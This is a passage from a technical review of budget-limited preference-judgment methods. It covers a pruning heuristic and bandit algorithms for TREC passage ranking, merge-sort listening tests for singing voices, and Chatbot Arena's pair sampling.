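The last two requirements exclude methods that keep comparing two candidates until one is clearly ahead, such as those of Falahatgar and colleagues. These methods cap the number of comparisons for a pair, but a tied pair will usually reach the cap. Yan (2022) notes in *Offline Evaluation via Human Preference Judgments*, a thesis that extends the study, that this cap can easily be hundreds or thousands of comparisons.

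### 1,000 comparisons for 100 items

Most published algorithms failed at least one requirement in theory, so Yan and colleagues simulated a few that might still work in practice. They used two artificial cases with 100 items each. In the ordered case, the items have a strict order, and the better of any two wins with probability 0.75. In the tied case, two equally good items each beat the other 98 with probability 0.75, and those 98 are tied with each other. Each algorithm ran 1,000 times on each case, with at most 1,000 comparisons per run.

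Three of the algorithms came from the bandit literature. Double Thompson Sampling chooses pairs by random draws, MergeDTS adapts it to large numbers of rankers, and Lin and Lu designed Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits with sports tournaments in mind. The fourth was a pruning heuristic that Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker developed for crowdsourcing, without reference to bandits, in *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020).

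| Algorithm | Ordered case: best item found | Tied case: one winner found | Tied case: both found | Comparisons | Most judges for any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | 124 | 710 | 7 | 1,000 | 4–24 |
| MergeDTS | 108 | 581 | 58 | 1,000 | 31–93 |
| Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits | 141 | 680 | 89 | 1,000 | 2–5 |
| Pruning heuristic | 502 | 666 | 94 | 599–759 | 2–5 |
| Pruning heuristic, extra final round | 510 | 733 | 81 | 624–781 | 3–6 |

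The last two columns give the range over the 1,000 runs of the ordered case.

The heuristic found the best item about four times as often as Double Thompson Sampling, with fewer comparisons. These counts make it look somewhat better than it is, because an algorithm may return several items, and a run counts as a success if the best item is among them. In the ordered case, 497 of the heuristic's runs ended in a tie for first place. Of all the items the heuristic returned, 34% were the best one, compared with 12% for Double Thompson Sampling, 8% for the round-efficient method and 7% for MergeDTS. An extra final round, which repeats the last comparisons with new judges, raised the heuristic's share to 40%.

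The Borda scores in the ordered case are very close together, at 0.750 for the best item, 0.745 for the second and 0.740 for the third. An algorithm that has seen each item against only a few opponents can hardly tell the top items apart. In the tied case, the two winners score 0.75 and all the others just under 0.50. Yan and colleagues had expected the ordered case to be easier because it satisfies the most common assumptions.

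### Why the bandit algorithms ran out of comparisons

With 1,000 comparisons, each item appears about 20 times on average, and at least 3,950 of the 4,950 possible pairs are never compared. For the ordered case, the standard fixed-confidence formula gives about 4,700 comparisons for 95% confidence, up to a constant.

*MergeDTS* (Li, Markov and colleagues, 2018) splits the candidates into small groups and merges the groups later, as MergeRUCB does. Within a group, the algorithm picks the first candidate by random draws, much as Double Thompson Sampling does. It then makes fresh draws and picks the opponent that does worst against the first candidate, to eliminate weak candidates quickly. A candidate drops out when its index against another member of the group falls below one half.

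The index is the same as RUCB's, except that a constant C is added to the step number t. Its allowance for luck after n comparisons of a pair is therefore √(α ln(t + C) / n). Yan and colleagues used the settings that Li and colleagues had found best, α of about 0.26 and C = 4,000,000, which make α ln(t + C) about 3.99. If a candidate wins 25% of its comparisons with another, its index falls below one half only when √(3.99/n) is less than 0.25, which takes 64 comparisons of that pair. At that rate, 1,000 comparisons are enough for about 15 eliminations, but finding a single winner takes 99 eliminations.

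Li and colleagues had tuned these settings on simulated clicks and run the algorithm for 100 million steps, which they estimated as about 1% of a commercial search engine's weekly traffic. In two of their three main experiments, MergeDTS had higher regret than Double Thompson Sampling at first and lower regret later. Yan and colleagues stopped MergeDTS after 1,000 steps, a hundred-thousandth of that run. They also tried other parameters for the competing algorithms, without success. The simulation is therefore good evidence that these algorithms don't suit a budget of ten comparisons per item, but it provides little evidence of how well they perform over the long runs they were built for.

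### The pruning heuristic

The heuristic has two settings, which were 7 and 9 in both the simulation and the live study. It works as follows:

1. If more than nine passages remain, pair each one at random with seven others, without repeating a pair. If the number of passages is odd, one of them gets an eighth opponent.
2. Ask one person to judge each pair.
3. Calculate the share of its comparisons that each passage won. This is an estimate of its Borda score among the remaining passages.
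4. Remove every passage that won less than half, and return to step 1.
5. When nine or fewer passages remain, compare every pair once and return the passage with the most wins, or several if they tie.

About half of the passages survive each round. A typical run with 100 passages looks like this:

| Round | Passages left | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 350 |
| 2 | 50 | 175 |
| 3 | 25 | 88 |
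| 4 | 13 | 46 |
| Final | 7 | 21 |
| Total | | 680 |

The pairs in a round depend only on which passages are left, so the evaluator can post all 350 comparisons of round 1 at once. Clarke and colleagues estimated that a comparison takes about a minute, so 35 workers who each do ten can finish the round in roughly ten minutes. A later round can pair the same two passages again, so some pairs in the simulation needed up to five judges.

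The total cost is also fairly predictable. Each round has about half as many comparisons as the one before, so the total is a little under seven comparisons per passage and hardly depends on the gaps. Clarke and colleagues used this to keep their cost below $4,000, choosing the settings 7 and 9 after a pilot on a tenth of their questions. Their study cost $3,879.60 for 15,349 judgments on 173 questions.

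However, seven comparisons are weak evidence for removing a passage. In Yan's thesis, the best passage's chance of surviving a round is the binomial probability that it wins at least half of its comparisons. If it beats each opponent with probability 0.75, as in the ordered case, that chance is 93%, and its chance of surviving four rounds to reach the final is 75%. With 15 opponents per passage, the chance per round would be 98%, but each round would cost about twice as much.

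The heuristic also divides its comparisons less evenly than Sequential Halving, which gives every round about the same number. In the example, the heuristic makes half of its comparisons in round 1 and only 3% in the final, where the passages are most alike. It leaves about 320 of the 1,000 comparisons unused, enough for 15 more votes on each of the 21 final pairs. But even perfect judgments in the final could not raise the success rate in the ordered case above 75%.

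### A simple knockout tournament did better

In the paper, Yan and colleagues concluded that only the pruning heuristic met their requirements. Yan revised this conclusion in the thesis after testing three more algorithms with the same limit of 1,000 comparisons. SELECT, a knockout tournament by Mohajer and colleagues, did best in the ordered case. It pairs the items at random, compares each pair a fixed number of times, and sends the item with the most votes to the next round. With ten votes per pair, the 99 contests took 990 comparisons.

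In the ordered case, SELECT found the best item in 715 of 1,000 runs, compared with 502 for the heuristic. An item that wins 75% of votes wins a ten-vote contest about 95% of the time, and the best item has to win about seven contests in a row, so its predicted success rate is roughly 70%, close to the observed rate. In the tied case, SELECT returned one of the two winners in 905 runs.

Like the heuristic, SELECT runs in rounds, and the evaluator can post the first 500 comparisons at once. It needs ten judges for every pair, which is feasible on a crowdsourcing platform. Its main drawback is that it always returns a single item, even when several are equally good. Yan considered both methods suitable and left testing SELECT with real judges to future work.

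A second algorithm, PARWiS, was designed for very small budgets. It found the best item 537 times, but used between 17 and 68 judgments on the pair it compared most often. The third, Active Ranking, succeeded only 175 times in the ordered case.

The two artificial cases have only gaps of 0.25 or zero, so they don't show what happens when the best item is only slightly better than the others. If the best item won 55% of its comparisons against each opponent, it would win seven SELECT contests in a row less than 4% of the time and survive four rounds of pruning about 14% of the time. With close gaps, then, neither method could reliably find the best item on this budget, and neither would reveal this to the evaluator.

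### The live run

Yan and colleagues then applied the heuristic to data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search technology organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Participants in its 2021 Deep Learning Track had submitted 63 runs, each a search system's ranked passages for every query. For each of 50 queries, the researchers took the top ten passages from every run.

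TREC's assessors had already graded these passages. For each query, the researchers started with the passages that had the highest grade and added lower grades only until they had at least five passages, leaving out irrelevant ones. The resulting sets ranged from 5 to 130 passages, with a median of 15 and a total of 1,570. This filter avoided many pointless comparisons, but it could miss the best passage if the assessors had graded it too low. In Clarke and colleagues' earlier study, which used the same filter, nearly a third of the winning passages had less than the top grade for their question.

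Each task on Amazon Mechanical Turk contained ten real pairs and three test pairs. Each test pair combined a known good answer with an off-topic passage. If a worker got fewer than 75% of the test pairs right, Yan and colleagues paid for the work but discarded the judgments.

The study produced 10,697 usable judgments: 9,713 for the heuristic and 984 for an extra final round. The total cost was $3,830.41, or nearly 36 cents per usable judgment. A task cost $2.40 including Amazon's fee and yielded ten judgments, so each should have cost 24 cents. About a third of the total went to discarded answers and debugging. An evaluator who divides the budget by the advertised price per task would therefore overestimate how many comparisons the budget covers.

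### Identical passages as a test of ties

After the run, Yan and colleagues found that 460 of the 1,570 passages had an exact duplicate in the same set. Workers had judged 169 pairs of identical texts, 1.7% of the heuristic's comparisons. Judging these pairs wasted some money, but the duplicates also provided an unplanned test, because a copy of the winning passage should do as well as the winner.

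In ten queries with at least one round of pruning, the top passage had duplicates, for a total of 12 duplicates across the ten queries. Nine of them reached the top five, and pruning removed the other three. The sample is small, but a loss of one in four is close to the rate expected from the simulation. The sets for these queries averaged about 50 passages, which takes roughly three rounds of pruning, and a passage that wins 75% of its comparisons is removed within three rounds about 20% of the time.

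The duplicates show that ties don't stall the heuristic or raise its costs. They also show that it can easily separate two identical passages, so a passage's elimination is weak evidence that it was worse than the winner.

### Two final rounds with different winners

In the extra final round, new workers judged the same pairs of finalists again. Because of ties, each of the two rounds produced 75 best passages for the 50 queries. The two rounds had at least one best passage in common for only 22 queries, and 25 in common overall.

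This weak agreement is not far above chance. The 984 extra judgments correspond to about seven finalists per query. Picking 1.5 winners per query at random from seven finalists in each round would have produced about 16 shared passages. Each pair of finalists gets only one vote per round, so a single worker's choice can change the winner.

Combining the two rounds reduced the number of best passages to 66. The combined result shared a winner with the first round for 40 queries and with the second for 39. Some of this overlap is automatic because the combined result includes the votes from both rounds.

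Clarke and colleagues had found similar disagreement between crowd workers and careful judges. They spent about 40 hours judging the passages for their 173 questions. Their best answer matched the crowd's for 36% of the questions and was among the crowd's top five for 82%. The heuristic therefore seems much better at finding a small group of good passages than at choosing the best one. If those passages are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

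### Scoring the search systems

Yan and colleagues scored the search systems by mean reciprocal rank. A system gets 1 for a query if it puts the best passage first, ½ if second, ¼ if fourth, and so on, and its overall score is the average over the queries. The highest-scoring run got 0.39.

The resulting order of the 63 runs agreed with an order based on all the preference judgments on more than 90% of the pairs of runs. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was over 0.8. This is not independent confirmation, because both orders rely on some of the same answers. A better check is to compare the order based on all the preferences with the one based on TREC's official grades, for which Yan's thesis reports a τ of 0.815.

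The order of search systems can be fairly stable even when the choice of best passage is not, because a good system tends to rank all the finalists highly and the errors partly cancel over 50 queries. But the choice of passage still matters. MS MARCO, a large collection of queries and passages, usually labels one relevant passage per query without trying to find the best one. When Yan and colleagues scored the runs with these labels, the resulting order had a τ below 0.5 with the order from all the preferences, and the run ranked first by the labels was just below the median by preferences.

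### Later use at TREC

TREC collected preference judgments the following year, but with a different algorithm. According to *A Preference Judgment Tool for Authoritative Assessment* (2023), NIST used an early version of the JUDGO tool to find up to ten best documents for each of 38 topics in the 2022 Health Misinformation Track. This took just over 2,200 judgments, or about 58 per topic. As in Yan and colleagues' study, a first pass reduced the number of documents to compare. Under the TREC (2022) guidelines, assessors judged which documents were useful before comparing them.

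JUDGO's algorithm, which resembles heap sort, allows ties but assumes that preferences are transitive, so it can infer many results without asking for them. That assumption makes more sense with NIST's judges than with a crowd, since *A Preference Judgment Interface for Authoritative Assessment* describes the tool as designed for trained assessors with time to consider each pair carefully. In *An Investigation of Preference Judging Consistency*, a study with 40 participants and 30 topics, Phan Minh found that identifying the top ten documents took about twice as many judgments as there were documents, whereas the pruning heuristic uses nearly seven per passage.

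Researchers have also used the heuristic's random pairings with language models as judges, where repeating a pair doesn't require a new person. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) again paired each passage with seven others, using data from the Deep Learning Tracks of 2019 to 2021. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, uses a language model to judge a Swiss-style tournament of 20 rounds. The first round pairs candidates at random, and each later round matches every candidate with a new opponent that has a similar number of wins. For 100 candidates, this takes 1,000 comparisons instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair, and the 50 comparisons in each round can run in parallel.

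## Synthetic speech: a live crowdsourced listening test

The pruning heuristic handles simultaneous judges by working in rounds. In *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning*, Yasuda and Toda (2024) instead ran a live test in which many listeners worked at once and every vote could influence the choice of the next pair.

Yasuda and Toda state two objections to using dueling-bandit methods, which they call online learning, with a crowd. First, online learning handles one answer after another, while many crowd workers judge the same systems at the same time and their answers arrive after a delay. Second, the organiser of a crowdsourced test pays for a fixed number of evaluations, but online learning has "unknown exact convergence complexity", so it may not finish within that number. Mohankumar and Khapra's replay had suggested that some algorithms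 tolerate short delays without changes. Yasuda and Toda chose a sorting algorithm and found that it needed changes.

Researchers usually evaluate synthetic speech with a mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The meaning of a score depends on the other clips in the test, and *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns against comparing scores from separate tests. Listeners also tend to use only part of the scale, which hides differences between systems of middling quality. Researchers therefore often follow the opinion test with a preference test on a few pairs of systems with similar scores. Yasuda and Toda wanted a single preference test that could rank all the systems.

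### Merge sort with votes

Their starting point was MERGE-RANK, which Falahatgar and colleagues introduced in 2017 alongside their knockout tournament. It applies merge sort, a standard sorting method in computer science, to noisy comparisons:

1. Split the systems into two halves, and keep splitting until each list contains one system.
2. Merge two lists by comparing the lowest-ranked system in each. The loser takes the next place in the merged list, counting from the bottom, and the next system in its old list replaces it.
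3. When one list is empty, add the rest of the other list on top. Continue merging until there is a single list.

Suppose one list ranks A below B and another ranks C below D. The algorithm first compares A with C. If A loses, it is last overall, and the algorithm compares B with C. If B also loses, it is third, and C and D go above it. Ordering the four systems took four comparisons instead of six, because the algorithm assumed that preferences are transitive and never compared A or B with D. For 27 systems, merge sort needs to compare between 60 and 104 of the 351 pairs.

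Each comparison is a series of votes. The maximum number of votes m comes from the Hoeffding formula in the first section, with a margin e and an error probability d. The algorithm can also stop earlier. After r votes, it computes a radius

c(r) = √(ln(4r²/d) / (2r))

and subtracts the distance between the observed win rate and one half. Yasuda and Toda call the result the error bias. Once it is no larger than e, the system that is ahead wins. The r² inside the logarithm allows for checking after every vote.

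They set e = 0.0877 and d = 0.05, which gives m = 240. If the win rate stays constant, a comparison ends after the following number of votes:

| Win rate of the better system | Votes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14 |
| 90% | 23 |
| 80% | 39 |
| 70% | 80 |
| 60% | 215 |
| 55% | 240 (the maximum) |

Any pair closer than about 59% to 41% uses all 240 votes. The system with more votes then wins, however small its lead.

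### Three listeners on the same pair

Yasuda and Toda illustrate the problem of simultaneous requests with three open comparisons and three listeners who arrive together. The server gives the first listener the pair with the largest error bias and, because no votes have come back yet, gives the other two the same pair. In the example, two votes are enough to decide it, although the settings in the table would require at least 14. The third vote is wasted, and the other two pairs still have no votes.

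To avoid this, the server counts the votes it has requested as well as those it has received. It chooses the next pair by expected error bias, which it calculates using a radius based on the number of votes requested and a win rate based on the votes received. For example, a pair with 50 votes and a win rate of 60% has an error bias of 0.25. If the server has requested another 50 votes, the pair's expected error bias is 0.16, and the next listener gets an open pair with a higher value if there is one. LDB-DF, one of the algorithms for delayed feedback, similarly reduces a pair's exploration bonus as soon as it sends out the pair.

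The published formula interferes with this repair because it sets the radius to 0.5 for a pair with no requests but to 1.48 for a pair with one. A server that followed the formula literally would keep choosing the same new pair until about 20 requests were out. To spread the listeners as in the example, the server has to treat a pair with no requests as the most uncertain.

Even with a corrected formula, some votes will still arrive after a pair is decided, because the server can't predict that the next few answers will settle it. The problem grows as the sort proceeds, because fewer comparisons are open. With 27 systems, 11 comparisons can start immediately, but only two merges can run at the same time in the next-to-last stage. In the last merge, up to 26 comparisons must run one after another, because each result determines the next pair. If 300 listeners are present then, most can only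 vote on a pair that already has enough requests or on pairs that the algorithm has already decided.

### Events instead of a loop

The original MERGE-RANK runs in a loop that requests a vote and waits for it. Yasuda and Toda replaced the loop with a server that responds to two kinds of event. When a listener asks for work, the server chooses a pair and adds one to that pair's request count. When a listener submits a vote, the server adds one to the pair's vote count and, if the first system won, one to that system's wins over the second. The server can make these additions in any order, so two votes that arrive together don't overwrite each other.

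The server then checks whether the pair has met the stopping rule or reached 240 votes. If so, it passes the winner to the merge, which can open the next comparison. Merges of separate lists don't depend on each other, so a slow pair in one list doesn't delay another.

### Fitting the worst case into the budget

Yasuda and Toda chose the margin so that even the slowest possible sort would fit within their fixed budget. If all 104 comparisons ran to 240 votes, the total would be 104 × 240 = 24,960, exactly the number of votes they had paid for. An evaluator with a different budget can divide it by the maximum number of comparisons to find m, then use the Hoeffding formula to find the margin. The margin shrinks slowly as the budget grows, and halving it to 0.044 would take about 100,000 votes.

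This calculation leaves no reserve for votes that arrive after a pair has been decided. In the worst case, even a few of these late votes would use up the budget before the sort was complete. In practice, many comparisons end early and the sort rarely needs the maximum number of pairs, which leaves some of the budget for late votes.

If the sort finishes before the money runs out, the server uses the remaining votes on the pairs with the largest error bias. The extra votes make the win rates of close pairs more precise, but they can't change the ranking, because the server passes the winner of each comparison to the merge only once.

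### Ranking 27 singing voices

*The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2023* (Huang, Violeta and colleagues, 2023) describes an international competition for programs that alter a recording so that a different singer appears to be singing. Yasuda and Toda used the 25 systems from the competition's first task, together with natural recordings of the source and target singers. They recruited 321 Japanese listeners, who heard two clips at a time and chose the more natural one. The test had 416 sets of 60 comparisons, and listeners gave an average of 78 votes each.

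The algorithm ranked the 27 systems by comparing 83 of the 351 possible pairs. It stopped 36 of these comparisons early and ran the other 47 to the maximum of 240 votes each. The comparisons used 15,248 votes, which left 9,712, or 39% of the budget. Judging all 351 pairs 240 times each would have taken 84,240 votes.

The votes went mainly to close pairs. System T12 won its first 14 votes against T19, the minimum needed to end a comparison. T19 and T18 were nearly tied and received 663 votes, more than any other pair. At the top of the ranking, listeners preferred the converted voice of T23 to the target singer's natural recording in 74% of 68 votes. In the competition's opinion test, however, English-speaking listeners gave no system a higher mean score than the natural recordings.

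Yasuda and Toda started the sort from the order of the competition's opinion scores to avoid the slowest sorts and to see how much preferences would change the order, but this made the test rely on an earlier evaluation with 13,440 ratings. From a random order, merge sort would compare about 97 pairs on average if every verdict were correct, so the earlier scores saved perhaps 14 pairs. Most of the reduction from 351 comes from sorting itself.

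Yasuda and Toda did not have a second group of listeners judge randomly chosen pairs. With the same budget, random selection would have given each of the 351 pairs about 71 votes, and a Bradley-Terry model could have combined them into a ranking. The experiment shows that adaptive selection works with a crowd, but not that it produces a better ranking than this simpler alternative.

### How many votes came too late

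The published counts show roughly how well the server avoided unnecessary votes. The figure of 15,248 is the sum of the votes each pair had when the algorithm decided it, so it excludes any that arrived later. Some pairs received very few late votes. For example, the algorithm chose between T15 and T05 after 209 votes, and that pair ended the test with 210.

Other pairs received far more votes. T12 and T19 had 152 by the end, 138 more than the algorithm needed. Yasuda and Toda say the extra votes came from spending the remaining budget, but that phase selects the pairs with the largest error bias. The closest pairs still had an error bias of 0.11 when the money ran out, while the error bias for T12 and T19 had dropped below 0.0877 at the 14th vote. A few later wins for T19 could have raised it briefly, but not for long enough to explain 138 votes. More likely, many listeners were working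 on this pair at once when the algorithm decided it.

The pairs that stopped early, excluding one that the algorithm decided wrongly, received about 2,000 votes after their decisions, or 8% of the budget. If most of these votes arrived during the sort, the ranking took noticeably more than 15,248 votes to complete. The budget was large enough to cover the extra votes here because the sort needed only 83 pairs.

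### A wrong verdict after 18 votes

The most serious error involved T02 and B01, a baseline system supplied by the organisers. T02 won only one of the first 18 votes, and the algorithm declared B01 the winner. By the end of the test, T02 had won 54% of the pair's 331 votes, but the ranking still placed B01 above T02 because later votes can't change a declared winner.

The algorithm followed its rule. After 18 votes, the radius is √(ln(4 × 18²/0.05) / 36) = 0.531. The observed win rate differs from one half by 0.444, so the error bias is 0.087, just below the margin of 0.0877.

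Yasuda and Toda explain the reversal by the 5% error probability that they had allowed for each pair. That explanation is doubtful. In Falahatgar and colleagues' proof, the 5% limit covers only pairs whose true gap is at least as large as the margin, and the final gap here was 0.04. The limit is also very cautious. If T02 really wins 54% of votes and the votes are independent, the chance of at most one win in 18 is

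0.46¹⁸ + 18 × 0.54 × 0.46¹⁷ ≈ 0.000019

or about twice in 100,000 tries. The test gave such an event 83 chances to occur, but even if every pair had been as close as this one, it would happen in only about one test in 600. The final win rate also includes the unusual start. T02 won about 57% of the other 313 votes, which makes the first 18 even less likely.

The votes were therefore probably not independent. The same listener may have judged the pair several times, or the first clips may have come from a song or singer that suited B01. If only three people had supplied the 18 votes, and each had consistently preferred one system, the chance that all three favoured B01 would be about 10%, even if 54% of listeners preferred T02.

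Researchers at Google found such dependence in ordinary listening tests. Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, repeated many tests and measured how much the results changed. For preference tests, the usual calculation, which treats all votes as independent, underestimated the variation by a factor of 1.67. Calculations that grouped votes by listener came close to the observed variation. Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023), in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, add that results depend on which raters take part and that individual raters change their behaviour over time.

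If the factor of 1.67 applied to Yasuda and Toda's test, 240 votes would give as much information as about 86 independent ones, and the margin would be 0.146 instead of 0.0877. The true factor could be higher or lower, since it depends on how many votes each listener casts on a pair.

Lowering the error probability would not have helped much. With d = 0.01 and the same run of losses, the algorithm would have stopped after 21 votes instead of 18, while the maximum per pair would have risen from 240 to about 344 votes and the worst-case total to about 35,800. Yasuda and Toda also suggest a larger margin, but the stopping rule would then end comparisons sooner. Requiring votes from a minimum number of different listeners would address the probable cause more directly.

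At least five other pairs changed winner after their decisions. All five ended between 48% and 51%, so these errors matter less. For instance, T13 led T21 with 55% after 240 votes but had 49% after 590.

### Errors in the whole ranking

The margin and the 5% limit apply to each comparison separately. Guaranteeing the complete ranking takes many more judgments, because every merge can add an error as large as the margin. The 27 systems go through up to five merges, so even if every verdict is correct within its margin, the errors could total 0.44, and the ranking could place one system above another that 94% of people prefer.

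Falahatgar and colleagues solve this by dividing the margin by the logarithm of the number of systems, and the error probability by the square of that number. For 27 systems, this gives a margin of about 0.018 and raises the maximum from 240 votes per pair to roughly 15,000, or nearly 1.6 million votes overall in the worst case. Their proof also assumes strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality, and no text dataset in Mohankumar and Khapra's study satisfied both.

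If votes are independent, the actual errors should be much smaller than these limits. A system with a true gap of exactly 0.0877 would then be behind after 240 votes only about 0.3% of the time, though dependence between votes could make errors more common. The guarantee is weak mainly because it must cover unfavourable cases.

### A comparison with opinion scores

Yasuda and Toda compared their results with the competition's opinion scores on the 83 pairs. They counted a pair as significant if a statistical test with 95% confidence found one system better.

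| | Opinion scores significant | Opinion scores not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences significant | 47 | 14 |
| Preferences not significant | 12 | 10 |

In total, the preference test found significant differences in 61 pairs and the opinion test in 59. However, the preference test used 24,960 votes, while the opinion test used only 13,440 ratings. For a fairer comparison, Yasuda and Toda also counted the significant pairs when the preference test converged, after 15,248 votes. They found 36 and concluded that their method was not yet as cost-effective as opinion scores.

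That conclusion may be too harsh, because 36 is also the number of pairs that the algorithm stopped early under its own, much stricter rule. Applying the test used for the final results to the win rates at each decision gives 54 significant pairs, including the mistaken result for T02 and B01. The opinion scores would still separate slightly more pairs, with fewer ratings. They also allow a comparison of any of the 351 pairs, while the preference test measured only 83 directly. However, the algorithm chose many of those 83 because listeners found them hard to separate, which favours the opinion scores in this count.

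The two methods picked opposite winners in nine of the 47 pairs that both found significant. Yasuda and Toda trust the preferences more, but the experiment has no independent measure of which method was right. The listeners also differed, since English speakers gave a quarter of the opinion ratings, while Japanese listeners gave all the preference votes.

Camp and colleagues provide some independent support for preferences. When they repeated their tests, the new results correlated with the originals at 0.975 for direct preferences and 0.835 for differences between two opinion scores. But they measured each system's opinion score in a separate test, whereas the singing competition's listeners rated all the systems in the same test.

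### Sixty systems in three tests

The same group extended the method to systems that arrive over time. In *Continual Subjective Evaluation Method of Speech by Merging Sort-based Preference Tests*, Yasuda, Yamagishi and Toda (2025) split 60 speech systems into two sets of 30, ranked each set, and merged the two rankings. They kept the same margin and the same maximum of 240 votes per pair. Opinion scores depend on which other systems are in the test, so scores from separate tests can't be merged this way.

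| Test | Task | Budget | Votes at convergence | Pairs compared | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rank 30 systems with INSERT-RANK | 24,960 | 14,977 | 70 | 28 |
| 2 | Rank 30 systems with MERGE-RANK, begin merging | 24,960 | 19,658 | 98 | 49 |
| 3 | Finish merging | 15,540 | 9,761 | 48 | 21 |

INSERT-RANK adds one system at a time to the top of a ranked list and moves it down past each neighbour that beats it, until it wins a comparison or reaches the bottom. This takes few comparisons if the starting order is almost right, and here that order again came from opinion scores. INSERT-RANK needed 70 pairs for its 30 systems, while MERGE-RANK needed 89 for the other 30. The merger used the remaining nine pairs in the second test.

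INSERT-RANK needed fewer comparisons than MERGE-RANK but was less suitable for a crowd. It can have only one pair open at a time, compared with up to 15 for MERGE-RANK, and it ran slowly when many listeners took part.

Only the third test was guaranteed to finish within its budget, because merging the last 50 systems takes at most 49 comparisons, or 11,760 votes. Ranking 30 systems can take 119 comparisons (28,560 votes) with MERGE-RANK and all 435 pairs (104,400 votes) with INSERT-RANK. Both finished within 24,960 votes because the starting order was roughly right.

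Yasuda and colleagues also addressed the probable cause of the earlier reversal by having as many different people as possible judge each pair, which should cancel out some individual biases. The final ranking agreed well with the opinion scores overall (Kendall's τ = 0.80), though many systems in the middle were in a different order.

### Other listening tests

The next edition of the singing competition also used Yasuda and Toda's method, which they named a dynamic preference test. Violeta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results*, used it to judge how closely systems imitated a singing style, such as vibrato or a breathy voice. In the usual test, listeners judge whether one converted clip matches a reference, which doesn't show which of two systems is closer. Direct comparison solves that problem, but Violeta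 and colleagues found that other qualities, such as how much the voice resembled the target singer's, could influence the choice. More votes would not correct this, because listeners would still not be judging style alone.

Sending out balanced batches of pairs also keeps a crowd busy. In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) propose Sort-MST, which gives each sound a rating like a chess player's and connects all the sounds through pairs with similar ratings. Like Hybrid-MST, it uses a spanning tree, so a batch for 27 systems always contains 26 pairs, even late in the test, when MERGE-RANK has only one open comparison.

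In simulations with 8, 16 and 32 sounds, Sort-MST consistently produced the most accurate rankings of the six methods tested, and its quality scores were about as accurate as Hybrid-MST's. When judgments were very noisy, simple methods that pair similar sounds sometimes did better than Hybrid-MST, perhaps because the noise made its predictions of the most informative pair less reliable. The simulations did not include MERGE-RANK. The simulated listeners also made independent errors, so the results don't show how Sort-MST would handle the kind of dependence that probably caused the algorithm's mistake about T02 and B01.

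Some large evaluations still choose their material at random. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a pairwise evaluation of speech synthesis in Indian languages, gave each rater 150 randomly sampled sentences and fitted a Bradley-Terry model afterwards. With this design, the organisers can assign tasks without waiting for earlier answers and can fix the cost in advance.

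## Language models: ranking from votes and paid judgments

Unlike Yasuda and Toda, who paid for a fixed number of votes on a fixed list of systems, Chatbot Arena limits neither. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in the site's first nine months. With 50 models, that averages about 200 votes for each of the 1,225 pairs. In a sample of these votes, graduate students who checked the answers against outside sources agreed with visitors 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90%.

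### How the site chooses pairs

Chiang and colleagues' rule draws each pair at random, with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval:

P(a) ∝ √(S_a / n_a) − √(S_a / (n_a + 1))

Here n_a is the number of votes on pair a, and S_a is the estimated variance of a vote. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates this rule with S_a set to p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the observed win rate.

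Suppose there are only three pairs of models. Two are evenly matched, one with 100 votes and the other with 400. In the third, one model has won 90% of 100 votes. The rule gives the next vote to the even pair with 100 votes with probability 58%, to the lopsided pair with probability 35%, and to the even pair with 400 votes with probability 7%. The number of votes a pair already has matters much more than how evenly matched it is. In the long run, an even pair gets only about 23% more votes than a pair with a 90% favourite, so the rule is close to uniform sampling. It measures every pair, unlike a dueling-bandit algorithm, which searches for the best model.

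The rule's savings were correspondingly uneven when Chiang and colleagues simulated votes from a Bradley-Terry model. Estimating the win rates of all pairs to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with uniform sampling. The public leaderboard ranks models by score, and estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with uniform sampling, a saving of only 5%.

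The site is now called Arena. Under its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. The April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave more frequent selection of new and leading models as an example of such an adjustment. Neither version gives exact weights. At least 20% of battles are between two public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased model.

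Showing good models more often is a way to minimise regret, since visitors, like search engine users, benefit from better answers. In 2025, Arena gave this benefit as its reason for doing so.

### A test with no last vote

A paid test divides a fixed budget among the pairs being compared. Arena's votes are free and keep coming, although someone has to pay to run the models. Arena lists a model once its score has stabilised, after at least 1,000 votes, and continues collecting votes afterwards.

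The list of models also changes often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records additions to the site's leaderboards on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026. Arena also retires older models, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the site changes its sampling weights as models come and go. An algorithm that eliminates losers until one system remains would never finish, because new models would arrive before it had picked a winner.

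Many votes are pending at any moment. A visitor may chat with both models for several turns before voting, or leave without voting. Drawing pairs at random still works well, because simultaneous visitors get different pairs and a few hundred missing votes barely change the probabilities.

Even a steady flow of votes leaves many ranks uncertain. Arena publishes a rank spread for each model, from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. In October 2026, Sargent and colleagues found that the leading model on the mathematics leaderboard had a spread of 1 to 29.

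### Adaptive choice biases averages and tests

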